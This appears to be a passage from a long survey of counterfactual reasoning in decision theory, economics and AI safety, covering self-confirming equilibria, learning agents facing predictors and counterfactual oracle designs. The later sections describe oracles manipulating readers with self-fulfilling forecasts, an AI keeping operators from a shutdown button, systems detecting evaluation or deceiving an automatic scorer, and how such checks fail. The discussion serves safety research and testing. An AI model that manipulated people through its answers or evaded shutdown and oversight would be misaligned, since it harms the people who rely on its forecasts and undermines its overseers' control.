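*Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) supports this. It discusses problems that no algorithm can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Another is the validity problem, which is to determine which formulas are true purely because of their logical form. If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem. But it is false that an algorithm could then also identify every truth of arithmetic. The usual view of counterfactuals would treat both claims as true because their shared condition is impossible. Jenny's examples are good evidence that some counterpossibles are informative and others are false.

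A critic can answer that these cases are easier than the one an FDT agent faces. Mathematicians don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so for them it could still be false, whereas an agent that has proved what it will do has no such uncertainty. Jenny's claims also belong to an established theory of how solving one problem would help solve another, but no comparable theory describes how a stranger's forecast would change if a program gave an output that it can't give.

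Soares and Fallenstein were less confident than the technical reply suggests. They wrote that it wasn't clear whether a satisfactory method exists, or even whether it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic an impossible output would break. Demski and Garrabrant conclude from the success of human reasoners that people are doing something we don't yet understand. That is a reason to keep looking for a method, but it doesn't settle either question, because people may not be using FDT's kind of supposition at all.

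### Agents that learn to predict themselves

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines self-prediction in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses acts for their expected reward. It treats itself as outside the environment, like someone playing a video game. The paper studies a version called joint AIXI, which predicts its own acts along with its observations and rewards. Joint AIXI reasons somewhat like EDT, because its own acts count as evidence about which hypothesis is right.

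Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each reward is 1 or 0 and equals the agent's latest act. For some sequences of acts, it never reliably learns to predict the reward. However many times it has seen the reward match the act, at some later step it will give the correct reward a probability that is below 1 by more than some fixed amount.

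Wyeth and Hutter also found a simple partial repair. The probabilities in the original model can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one made the agent's predictions converge on the truth in every computable environment without randomness, whatever actions the agent took. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this extends to environments that involve chance, but they think it unlikely.

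The failure may never occur in practice, because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective oracles as a more complete repair. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It lets an agent include agents like itself among its hypotheses, which removes the mismatch that causes joint AIXI's problems. A program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, but the model still assumes unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter also say it is unclear how the model would handle an agent that repeatedly improves itself.

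These repairs help an agent predict its own acts and their consequences, but this is not enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent in that problem already correctly predicts that it will take the $5 and receive $5. It is mistaken about what would happen if it took the $10, and accurate predictions about the acts it does take won't correct that.

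## Mistakes about actions never taken

The agent in the five-and-ten problem keeps taking the $5 because nothing that happens afterwards contradicts its belief about the $10. People can get stuck the same way without proving anything. Suppose the commuter now drives to work. Her usual road is worth 6 points a day to her. She thinks another road would be worth 4, but it would be worth 10. She never takes it, so she loses 4 points a day. Her estimate for the usual road is right, and she learns nothing about the other road by driving on the usual one.

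People tend to discover their overestimates by acting on them. If the other road were worth 4 and she thought it was worth 10, she would try it, be disappointed and go back. So the mistakes that last are mostly underestimates of untried options.

Whether one trial is worthwhile depends on how sure she is. Suppose she gives the other road a probability p of being worth 10, and otherwise expects it to be bad enough to bring her average estimate down to 4. A trial costs her 2 points on average, the difference between 6 and 4. If the road turns out to be worth 10, she gains 4 points on each of the n days that remain. The trial pays when

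4 × p × n > 2,

which means when n is above 1/(2p). If p is 25%, she needs more than two further days on the job, and if p is 1%, more than 50. If she is certain that the road is bad, p is zero and no number of days is enough. This assumes that one trip reveals what the road is worth. If she happens to try it on the morning of an accident, she may come away more convinced of her mistake.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

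Economists call a stable pattern of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define it by two conditions. Each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when all players follow their strategies. His beliefs about situations that never arise may be false. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, each strategy must be a best response to the other players' actual strategies, including their plans for situations that never arise.

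For example, a baker earns 3 by selling all her bread in her own shop. She could instead offer some to the café next door. If the café accepts, she earns 5 and the café gains 2. If it refuses, she earns 1 and the café gains nothing. The café's owner would accept, but the baker believes he would refuse, so she never offers. This is a self-confirming equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because her best response to the owner's actual plan is to offer.

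In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), the same economists call such false beliefs "superstitions" and argue that they also underlie the Lucas critique. That critique is Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in economic data may break down when a government changes its policy to exploit them. Unlike the baker, whose superstition stops her from acting, a government that acts on a superstition has a chance to discover its mistake.

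The problem seems less serious in some repeated games. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Kalai and Lehrer showed that when players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, any self-confirming pattern leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. In the baker's game, this is an equilibrium in which the café owner really does plan to refuse, so the baker is right not to ask. The result fails in more general settings, where agents also have to learn what their actions are worth. An agent may then believe that any departure from its current policy would be disastrous, and never depart from it to find out. The commuter is in a similar position, since her mistake is about a road and not about another player's plans.

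The Nash equilibrium in the baker's game has its own flaw, which is that the owner plans to refuse. This is a bad plan, but it doesn't lower his payoff because the baker never asks. In 1975, Reinhard Selten introduced a test for such plans, now called trembling-hand perfection. We imagine that every player makes each possible mistake with some small probability, and let these probabilities shrink towards zero. A set of strategies passes if there is some pattern of shrinking mistakes against which each strategy remains a best response. If the baker asks by mistake one day in a thousand, planning to refuse lowers the owner's payoff by an average of 0.002 a day. It lowers his payoff however rare the mistakes are, so the plan fails. Planning to accept passes, and the baker then asks on purpose.

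Trembling-hand perfection tests plans rather than beliefs. In Selten's model, players know one another's strategies and their mistakes are hypothetical, so the test doesn't help a baker who is wrong about her neighbour. The result can also depend on which mistakes we imagine. Suppose she could offer fresh loaves, which would gain the café 2, or stale ones, which would lose it 2, and the owner can't tell which he is getting. If she normally offers neither, his best reply to an offer depends on which offer she is more likely to make by mistake. Refusing now passes the test, because the test requires only one pattern of mistakes that justifies refusal.

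### When no model on the list is true

The baker could correct her belief by asking once. An agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth may stay wrong even if she tries everything. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea of equilibrium to such agents. Each player's strategy must be optimal given her belief, and she may believe only in the models that fit best among those she considers possible. For a single agent with no private information, they measure how badly a model θ fits by

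K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))].

Here σ(x) is how often she takes the action x, y is what follows, Q is the true probability of y and Q_θ is its probability under the model. The average E uses the true probabilities. An action she never takes has a weight of zero, so a model can be badly wrong about it without fitting any worse. If the truth is among her models, the result is a Nash equilibrium when her experience singles it out and a self-confirming equilibrium when it doesn't.

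In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20, so she should always charge 2. She believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. Average sales are actually 42 − 4 × price, which she doesn't consider. If she always charges 2, the model that fits best is 40 − 3 × price. It predicts revenue of 100 at the high price, so she raises her price. If she always charges 10, every model that fits predicts more revenue at the low price, so she lowers it again.

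In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 on 35 days out of 36 and 10 on the other day. She then believes that demand is 40 − (10/3) × price, which would give revenue of about 66.7 at either price. Unlike the commuter, she sees evidence against her belief. Whenever she charges 10, she expects to sell nearly 7 units but sells about 2. But no other model on her list fits her whole record better, so she keeps experimenting without correcting her belief.

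In another example, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so her feedback has no effect. Good performances still tend to come before worse ones, and bad performances before better ones, because unusual results rarely repeat. An instructor who overlooks this regression to the mean thinks her feedback is responsible. If she praises everything above average and criticises everything below it, the students she praises get worse by 0.8 on average, and the ones she criticises improve by 0.8. She therefore starts to criticise good performances too, and only the damage to her reputation restrains her. If criticising a performance s points above average does 2s of damage to her reputation, then in equilibrium she criticises everything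 below about 0.88, which is 81% of performances.

A wrong model can also lead to the right choice. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker under a progressive income tax who thinks the tax takes the same share of every extra dollar. Suppose she fits a straight line relating tax to income, without forcing it through zero. If random changes in her income follow a bell curve, she correctly estimates the average tax on an extra dollar at her usual income and works the right amount. If she instead assumes that the tax takes a fixed share of her whole income, she mistakes her average rate for her marginal one. Someone who pays 20% overall but 40% on an extra dollar would work too much. To choose well, she needs a model that is right about small changes in effort, even if it is wrong about large ones.

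Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players repeatedly update such beliefs and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But their behaviour may never settle down.

### Wrong causal diagrams

The instructor has a false belief about causes, and somebody who understood it could take advantage of her. *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (Spiegler, 2020) works out which false causal beliefs allow this. The agent in the paper has a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. He uses unlimited data to measure how each variable depends on its supposed direct causes, then combines these measurements as if the diagram were true. After observing one variable, he estimates the others. Someone can systematically fool him if his estimate of a variable can be wrong on average, not just on particular occasions.

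Spiegler proves that the agent's estimates are right on average for every possible set of data if and only if his diagram is "perfect", meaning that an arrow joins any two variables that are both direct causes of a third. The theorem assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring and that the agent observes only one variable. If he observes several, a perfect diagram guarantees this accuracy only if arrows join every pair of the observed variables, or if those variables form groups that are each fully joined in this way, with no path between the groups. If the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve for several variables), his estimates are right on average whatever diagram he uses.

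In one of Spiegler's examples, a firm's product is good (1) or bad (0) with equal probability, and the firm can sponsor a review. The review's score equals the product's quality, plus 1 if the firm sponsored it. A customer sees the score but not whether the review was sponsored. She knows that quality and sponsorship both affect scores, but she thinks firms sponsor good and bad products equally often. Her diagram has arrows from quality and sponsorship to the score but none between quality and sponsorship, so it isn't perfect.

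If sponsoring costs almost nothing, the firm's best strategy is to sponsor half of its bad products and none of its good ones. The customer knows from past data that the firm sponsors a quarter of all reviews. The table compares her estimates with the true values and with a cynic's estimates. The cynic thinks quality affects scores only through sponsorship.

| | Chance of a good product after a score of 1 | After a score of 0 | Average estimate |
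|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Customer | 3/4 | 0 | 9/16 |
| Cynic | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The firm raises its average reputation by 1/16, which Spiegler proves is the most it can gain in his example. The cynic's diagram is perfect, so her average estimate is correct.

But an agent whose estimates are right on average can still make bad decisions. Suppose the product costs 0.6 and a good one is worth 1. The customer buys after a score of 1 and gains slightly on average, because two thirds of those products are good. The cynic buys only after a score of 0, when the product is certainly bad, and loses 0.6 each time. A person who thinks that nothing affects anything else also has a perfect diagram, because it has no arrows. Spiegler's theorem therefore shows when an agent can trust the average of her estimates, but not when she can trust the decisions she bases on them. His *Behavioral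 Causal Inference* derives upper limits on what people lose when they control for the wrong variables in estimating the effects of their actions.

### Learning against a predictor

Trying the other road helps the commuter because the road is the same however often she uses it. In a Newcomb-like problem, the value of an act can depend on how likely the agent is to take it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such problems with learning programs that estimate the reward for each act from experience and favour the act with the highest estimate. The environment responds to the program's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act.

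A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only acts that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the agent's policy exactly. Two-boxing is then ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because under either policy, taking both boxes would give the agent $1,000 more than taking one.

Bell and colleagues prove that these programs can't converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable. If one of them settled on such a policy, occasional experiments would draw it away, as they did the exploring agent in the previous section. So a program facing this predictor can't settle on one-boxing, even though one-boxing pays a thousand times as much as the policy it can settle on.

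Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists, but it may involve randomising. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death chooses a city by sampling from the man's policy. With the payoffs given earlier, staying and fleeing are worth the same to him only if he flees with probability 49.95%, so this is the only ratifiable policy. In some other problems, they say, a program normally can't converge to the ratifiable policy, so it never settles on a policy.

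An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this finding. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), simple learning programs faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and learned the acts with the highest expected utility. The two findings are compatible if the experiment's predictions matched every act, including random ones. A program that randomly took both boxes would then find the opaque box empty, and would learn to take only one box.

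A short experiment can mislead an agent even if the predictor takes the experiment into account. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat the choice it made most often in its last five rounds, and the agent has always taken both boxes. If the agent switches to one box, it wins nothing for three rounds, forgoing the $3,000 it would have won by taking both, and then wins $1,000,000 in every round. In an experiment of one or two rounds, it would have seen only the loss. Aryal and colleagues conclude from such problems that agents should evaluate whole policies, as their infra-Bayesian agent does.

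### Treating a deviation as evidence

An agent could also allow for the possibility that others would change their behaviour along with it. Meulemans and colleagues describe "embedded" agents that do this. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and revises them when it observes something. An embedded agent has hypotheses about universes that include the agent itself, and it also revises them based on its own actions. When it considers departing from its usual behaviour, it estimates what kind of universe it would probably be in if it did so, and it may conclude that a similar agent would do the same. This is evidential decision theory (EDT) applied to a series of choices.

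In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one by this reasoning, and its beliefs match what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games, provided their hypotheses include the truth and never rule out an act entirely. They call a pattern an "embedded equilibrium" only if it is optimal given how similar the agents really are.

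They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns probability α to this, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from a pool of possible policies. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Cooperating therefore earns 1 more than defecting if the other is a copy, and 1 less if it isn't, so each agent should cooperate once α exceeds 1/2.

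If α is below one half, both agents start by defecting. Every round in which they both defect is evidence that they are copies, because a stranger might have cooperated. Let m be the chance that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far. The agents start cooperating when

α > m / (1 + m).

Suppose a tenth of the policies in the pool always defect, and the rest behave as if they tossed a coin each round. Then m is 55% after one round, 32.5% after two and about 21% after three. If α is 20%, the agents need m to fall below 25%, so they defect three times and cooperate from then on. If α is 9%, they need m to fall below 9.9%, but it never falls below 10%, so they defect forever.

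The agents that defect for ever would both do better by cooperating, but each thinks the other is slightly more likely to be a stranger than a copy. More rounds won't correct this, because a copy would behave the same way as a stranger who always defects. Random exploration could make things worse if each agent explored independently. An agent that cooperated at random would nearly always meet defection, and would probably take this as proof that the other wasn't a copy.

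Meulemans and colleagues favour a large α because they prefer simple hypotheses, and the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents. A large α also has a practical advantage, because an agent that wrongly expects a copy will find out the first time a stranger defects against it, while one that wrongly expects a stranger may never find out.

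As the previous section explained, EDT's formula gives no value for cooperating when an agent is certain to defect. Meulemans and colleagues supply one with a method much like Selten's. They take a series of beliefs in which every act has some chance, let these approach the agent's actual beliefs, and use the limit. The answer depends on which series they take. In the limit, a copy of the agent would cooperate too if the rare cases of cooperation come from a change of mind that the copy would share, but would defect if they come from separate slips. Both series approach the same certainty of defecting, so nothing the agents do can show which series is right.

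### Checking only the act taken

An informal proposal on an online AI forum would score agents directly on their counterfactuals. For each act, the agent forecasts how likely each payoff would be if it took that act. It usually takes the act with the highest expected payoff by its own forecasts, and occasionally takes an act at random. It scores well if it earns a lot and its forecast for the act it took was accurate. Its forecasts for the other acts don't count, because nobody sees what those acts would have earned.

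On an ordinary day, the commuter forecasts 6 for her usual road and gets 6, so she would get full marks for accuracy. The agent in the five-and-ten problem would too. Their low earnings would lower their scores, but only someone who knew about the better option could recognise those earnings as low.

Random acts expose some of these errors, but slowly. If the commuter picks a road at random on 2% of days, she takes the other road on 1% of all days and finds that her forecast for it was off by 6 points. Her forecasting error averages only 0.06 points over all days, while she loses 4 points on 99 days out of 100.

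The proposal also lets the agent receive a signal revealing whether its next act will be random. The commuter could then learn to forecast 10 for the other road on days when she will choose at random, and still forecast 4 on ordinary days. Every forecast that anyone could check would be correct, but she would still lose 4 points on every ordinary day.

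## Agents instructed to reason from a false premise

A forecaster who knows which of her forecasts people will check can be careless about the rest. Some designers of AI systems plan to check only a few forecasts, chosen at random, which nobody will read. They instruct the system to assume that every forecast is one of these, although people will read nearly all of its forecasts. This assumption is meant to remove any reason the system might have to influence its readers.

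### Why accuracy can reward influence

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change events. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle whose forecast of rising share prices leads people to buy, which raises prices.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year, and the oracle wouldn't change that by announcing a forecast of 5%. If it announced 99% instead, depositors would rush to withdraw their money and the bank would have a 99% chance of failing. Either forecast would be correct once announced. Now suppose the designers penalise the oracle by the square of its error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.0475 for announcing 5% and 0.0099 for announcing 99%. An oracle that foresees how depositors will react therefore scores better by causing the run, because a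 bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assume the worst about such a system. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. Switching it off and destroying every answer unread would be safe but useless. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

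1. The oracle gives its answer, and with some small probability an "erasure" occurs.
2. If there is no erasure, the operators end the oracle's run with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error is one example. Since nobody reads o when I is 1, o can't affect F on the occasions that count. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be if its answer stays hidden.

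With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle's average penalty for answering 5% about the bank is 0.01 × 0.0475, or about 0.0005. If it answers 99% and nobody reads the answer, there is no run and the bank still has a 5% chance of failing. The average penalty for that answer is 0.01 × 0.931, or about 0.0093, so the false alarm's penalty is now nearly twenty times the honest answer's. Making erasures rarer shrinks both penalties by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which answer is better. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

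Rare erasures do slow training, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions yield about 100 scored answers. To learn from experience that banks of a certain kind fail 5% of the time, with a standard error of one percentage point, the oracle needs 475 scored cases, which takes about 47,500 questions. If a kind of question comes up only 100 times, the oracle has a 37% chance of never receiving a score for it. Raising the erasure rate to 10% would reduce the 47,500 questions to 4,750, but users would lose one answer in ten.

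Armstrong and O'Rourke let several questions share one erasure, so each erasure yields more scores. But an automatic system must be able to settle every question. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which answers are erased only in the imagined world where the agent plans, so users lose none. However, the agent's idea of what happens when nobody reads an answer may never be tested in reality, so a mistake about it could last as long as the baker's mistake about the café.

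### Describing the wrong world

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, profits range from 0 to 25. If the public sees it, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the network publicly predicts 6.

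The network learned only from erasures, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions stayed above zero because it was predicting the profits that companies would have made without publicity. By the formula for profits, the average squared error on published predictions should settle at about 19 if the network sees all the companies equally often, or a typical error of more than 4. For the company that would have earned 6 without publicity, the only prediction that comes true once published is 10.5.

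Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read an answer knows that the premise is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world. This objection is good if the reader is an investor, who wants to know that the company will earn 7.8, but weaker if the reader wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. A regulator who reads that a bank has a 5% chance of failing may lend it money and save it. A forecast that already allowed for the loan might show so little risk that the regulator would see no need to lend.

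### Events the agent can't manipulate

Two years before the oracle paper, Armstrong (2015) proposed a general method in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*. The designers pick a random event X that the agent can't affect, such as the outcome of a chaotic process or a recorded result that nobody has revealed yet, and make whatever they care about depend on X. For example, a button might change the agent's goals only if X = 1. The designers make X = 1 almost certain and have the agent reason as if X = 0. On that assumption, pressing the button wouldn't change the agent's goals, so the button gives it no reason to stop anyone from pressing it. Having the agent assume that nobody presses the button would be less secure, because the agent may be able to influence whether anyone does.

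Soares pointed out in a comment that an agent which chose its acts this way would be following causal decision theory (CDT). If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right when X = 1, but the agent may depart from the forecast when X = 0, an agent that assumes X = 0 takes both boxes and almost always finds the opaque one empty. Armstrong replied that he meant the method for events that could have turned out differently, not for the agent's own options. In another of Soares's examples, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy has to decide whether the copy would also defect if the agent did. Using a random event to break the link between them means assuming that the copy wouldn't, and Armstrong's method gives no reason to assume this. The method removes the agent's motive to tamper with the button, but the agent still needs a decision theory for its other choices.

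Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, warned that conditioning on a very unlikely event can produce strange beliefs. Suppose an oracle assigns a one-in-a-million probability to being in a staged test where every answer is erased. Assuming an erasure raises that probability to about one in 10,000 if the normal erasure rate is 1%, but to 99.9% if the normal rate is one in a billion. In the second case, the oracle's answers would describe the staged test instead of the real world. Designers therefore can't make erasures as rare as they like, even if they have plenty of data.

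Christiano's more serious worry was how people would behave if the unlikely event happened. He discussed an AI that assumes the explosives meant to destroy it will never go off, although the button that triggers them works 99.9999% of the time. If the button failed, the operators would probably panic and switch the AI off some other way. An AI that foresaw this would still have a reason to keep them away from the button. Christiano had no general objection to conditioning on reasonably likely events.

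Christiano also saw little point in distinguishing an AI that falsely believes the explosives won't go off from one that knows the truth but decides as if they won't, because the two behave identically. Rubi and Johannes think the difference matters for oracles. An oracle that knows people will read its answer might use the answer to influence them, much as someone asked whether Superman could beat Harry Potter might answer to impress friends. They would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it can affect anything, but they admit that removing this knowledge is hard and may make the oracle less capable. Christiano is right if the system's objective depends only on the imagined world. But training might instill some other objective, which only the system that knows the truth could act on.

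### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. A user could put the false premise in the question by asking how likely an event is, assuming that the system's answer has no influence, perhaps because somebody deletes it immediately. Nobody has to delete anything, which avoids the drawbacks of real erasures, but the system must instead work out from its other data what would happen if its answer went unread.

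They acknowledge that this fails if the premise contradicts the training data. The conditional probability is then undefined (0/0), as it is for an action an agent is certain it won't take. Training can't favour one answer over another, so a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives.

Very unlikely premises also make estimates unreliable. Suppose a premise has a probability of one in a million, and the system estimates the joint probability of the premise and an event at 3 in 10 million. Dividing the joint probability by the premise's probability gives the event a 30% chance if the premise holds. An error of 1 in 10 million in the joint estimate would change this to 20% or 40%. Bengio and colleagues suggest refusing questions whose premises are impossible or fall below some small probability, especially if harm could result.

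They also propose running a second instance of Scientist AI to judge whether showing people the first one's answer would cause harm or break ethical rules. The second instance doesn't change the answer. This is a sensible precaution, since an honest answer can still be dangerous to publish. But the second instance has to predict what happens when people read the answer, so it can't reason from the false premise and loses that protection. The two instances may also share faults.

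The plans have since changed. Heitzig cites *The Scientist AI*, a March overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), as recommending only counterfactual questions. In July, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead had the system predict what will happen once people receive its answer. They rely on a training process that never rewards an answer for its effects. A separate program withholds the answer if the predicted extra harm is too great.

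This meets Heitzig's objection about the wrong world, but it brings back the problem that several answers would each come true if announced. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct. The July design lets the separate program choose among such answers by explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule, so that no choice is needed. For simple questions, if people react regularly enough, the set is a range from what would happen with no answer to the value that repeated updating would reach. For the fictional company, the corresponding range is 6 to 10.5, and reporting it would be honest but would not help an investor much.

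### How influence returns

Even a correctly trained counterfactual oracle can make self-fulfilling predictions if people also see answers from another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the second oracle predicts 6 for the fictional company and the public sees this, the company earns 7.8. The first oracle's score then depends on an outcome that the second oracle influenced, so the first learns to predict 7.8. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask a second oracle, perhaps with the question reworded, because operators will want an answer.

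Rubi and Johannes also consider two firms that each have a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle assumes that its own prediction stays hidden but expects people to read the other's. If one predicts 6, the other predicts 7.8, the first then predicts 8.88, and so on until both reach 10.5. This is dangerous in the case of the bank, which has two possible forecasts. If each oracle expects the other to announce 99%, both will announce it, and the bank will probably fail.

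Assuming that the oracle doesn't exist is no better, because people in the imagined world would want to build one. A world where nobody can build one is very unlike ours, and designers have no way to collect training data from it.

### Evidence and tests

The 26-company network appears to be the only trained example of a counterfactual oracle. It shows that the training rule matters even for a system with no goals. If Armstrong and O'Rourke had trained the network on published outcomes by the same method, its prediction for the company in the example would have drifted from 6 towards 10.5. But the network could only output a number for each company, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the method would restrain a system that can plan to manipulate people.

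For the July design, Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers are small, but they have not measured them in a trained system. They suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on their objective could provide some evidence.

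Someone testing a system of this kind should look for several failures:

- **It can tell when people will read its answer.** A counterfactual oracle earns nothing on those occasions, so its training doesn't constrain what it says. Hints about whether an erasure is coming should make no difference to its answers. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems can already detect when people are evaluating them.
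- **Its answers depend on how rare erasures are.** If changing the stated rate from 1% to one in a million changes the answer, the system may be explaining the erasure with a strange hypothesis.
- **Equivalent premises give different answers.** "Somebody deletes the answer" and "the answer never arrives" should normally lead to the same forecast. If they don't, the premise may be too improbable to determine one.
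- **Hidden answers leak.** The tester should check whether people asked again elsewhere after an erasure.
- **It deceives the automatic scorer.** Comparing the scores with independent records of what happened could reveal this.

Rare manipulation would be easy to miss. If one published answer in 1,000 were manipulative, a tester would have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Using the test results to choose the version of the oracle with the best record on published answers would also favour one that predicted 10.5 for the company over one that predicted 6. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between versions of their predictor by their accuracy after release.

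## Whether counterfactual reasoning deserves trust

A counterfactual oracle can be accurate only if there is a right answer about what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Most ways of comparing options also need such answers. Critics have argued that these answers are nearly always false, that good decisions don't need them, that they make no sense if the past determines what we do, and that agents invent them.

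### Chance and "would"

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, the philosopher Alan Hájek starts with a coin that nobody will ever toss. He argues that if coin tossing is a matter of chance, nothing settles how the coin would land, so "if someone tossed it, it would land heads" is false. It is false even if the chance of tails is only one in a million, because the coin might still land tails. Under quantum mechanics, a person who jumps has a tiny chance of not coming down, so "if I jumped, I would come down" is false too. By the same reasoning, the commuter's belief that the bus would get her to work is also false.

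Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome, short of certainty, isn't enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. He imagines tossing the biased coin 100 million times. If a high chance were enough, the first toss would land heads, and so would every other toss. But we should expect about 100 tails, and the chance of getting none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The same rule therefore implies that at least one toss would land tails, which contradicts the first conclusion. The argument works for any threshold below certainty, given enough tosses.

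Hannes Leitgeb nevertheless counts a very high chance as enough to make a "would" claim true, so most everyday claims survive. But claims that are each true by this standard may not be true together. If each of a plan's 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of success, each step "would" succeed by a 99.9% standard, but the whole plan has only a 37% chance.

Hájek accepts that "if I jumped, I would come down with chance 0.99999993" may well be true. He builds this into a definition in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), which counts "If A were the case, C would be the case" as true when the chance of C given A was exactly 1 shortly before the time of A. If that chance was p, the true claim is that C would have had probability p. On this definition, everyday claims with chances close to 1 are false but approximately true, like the claim that France is hexagonal.

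This concession gives a decision-maker most of what she needs, because she can calculate expected utility from the chances without knowing which outcome would occur. Hájek calls ignoring small chances a rounding error, and whether it matters depends on the stakes. Suppose each bike ride carries an extra one-in-a-million risk of death, and the commuter would lose 40 years of life if she died. That is about 21 million minutes, so she loses an average of 21 minutes of life per ride, more than the 11 minutes she saves by not taking the bus. If she reasons only that she would arrive safely, she misses a good argument for the bus.

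But the right chance can be hard to state. A coin dropped from an inch above the table may not have an even chance of heads, and "if someone tossed it" doesn't specify the height. Hájek also thinks that free acts may have no chance at all, which is a problem for anyone whose plans depend on other people's decisions. Such a planner can still use their own degrees of belief, or a range of probabilities wide enough to cover the possibilities.

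Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, has a more technical worry. He argues that decision-makers need probabilities for statements such as "if I did this, that would result", and that nobody knows a coherent way to assign them. The obvious proposal is that the probability of "if A, then B" always equals P(B | A). David Lewis showed where this leads. Someone who learns that B is true must give the conditional a probability of 1, and someone who learns that B is false must give it 0. Before learning either, she should therefore give it

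P(B) × 1 + (1 − P(B)) × 0 = P(B).

So P(B | A) equals P(B), and carrying an umbrella doesn't change the probability of getting wet. Shaffer also criticizes the alternative proposals. But the proof shows only that a conditional probability isn't always the probability of some statement. An agent who uses Lewis's own formula for causal decision theory (CDT) assigns probabilities to hypotheses about chances and doesn't need such a statement.

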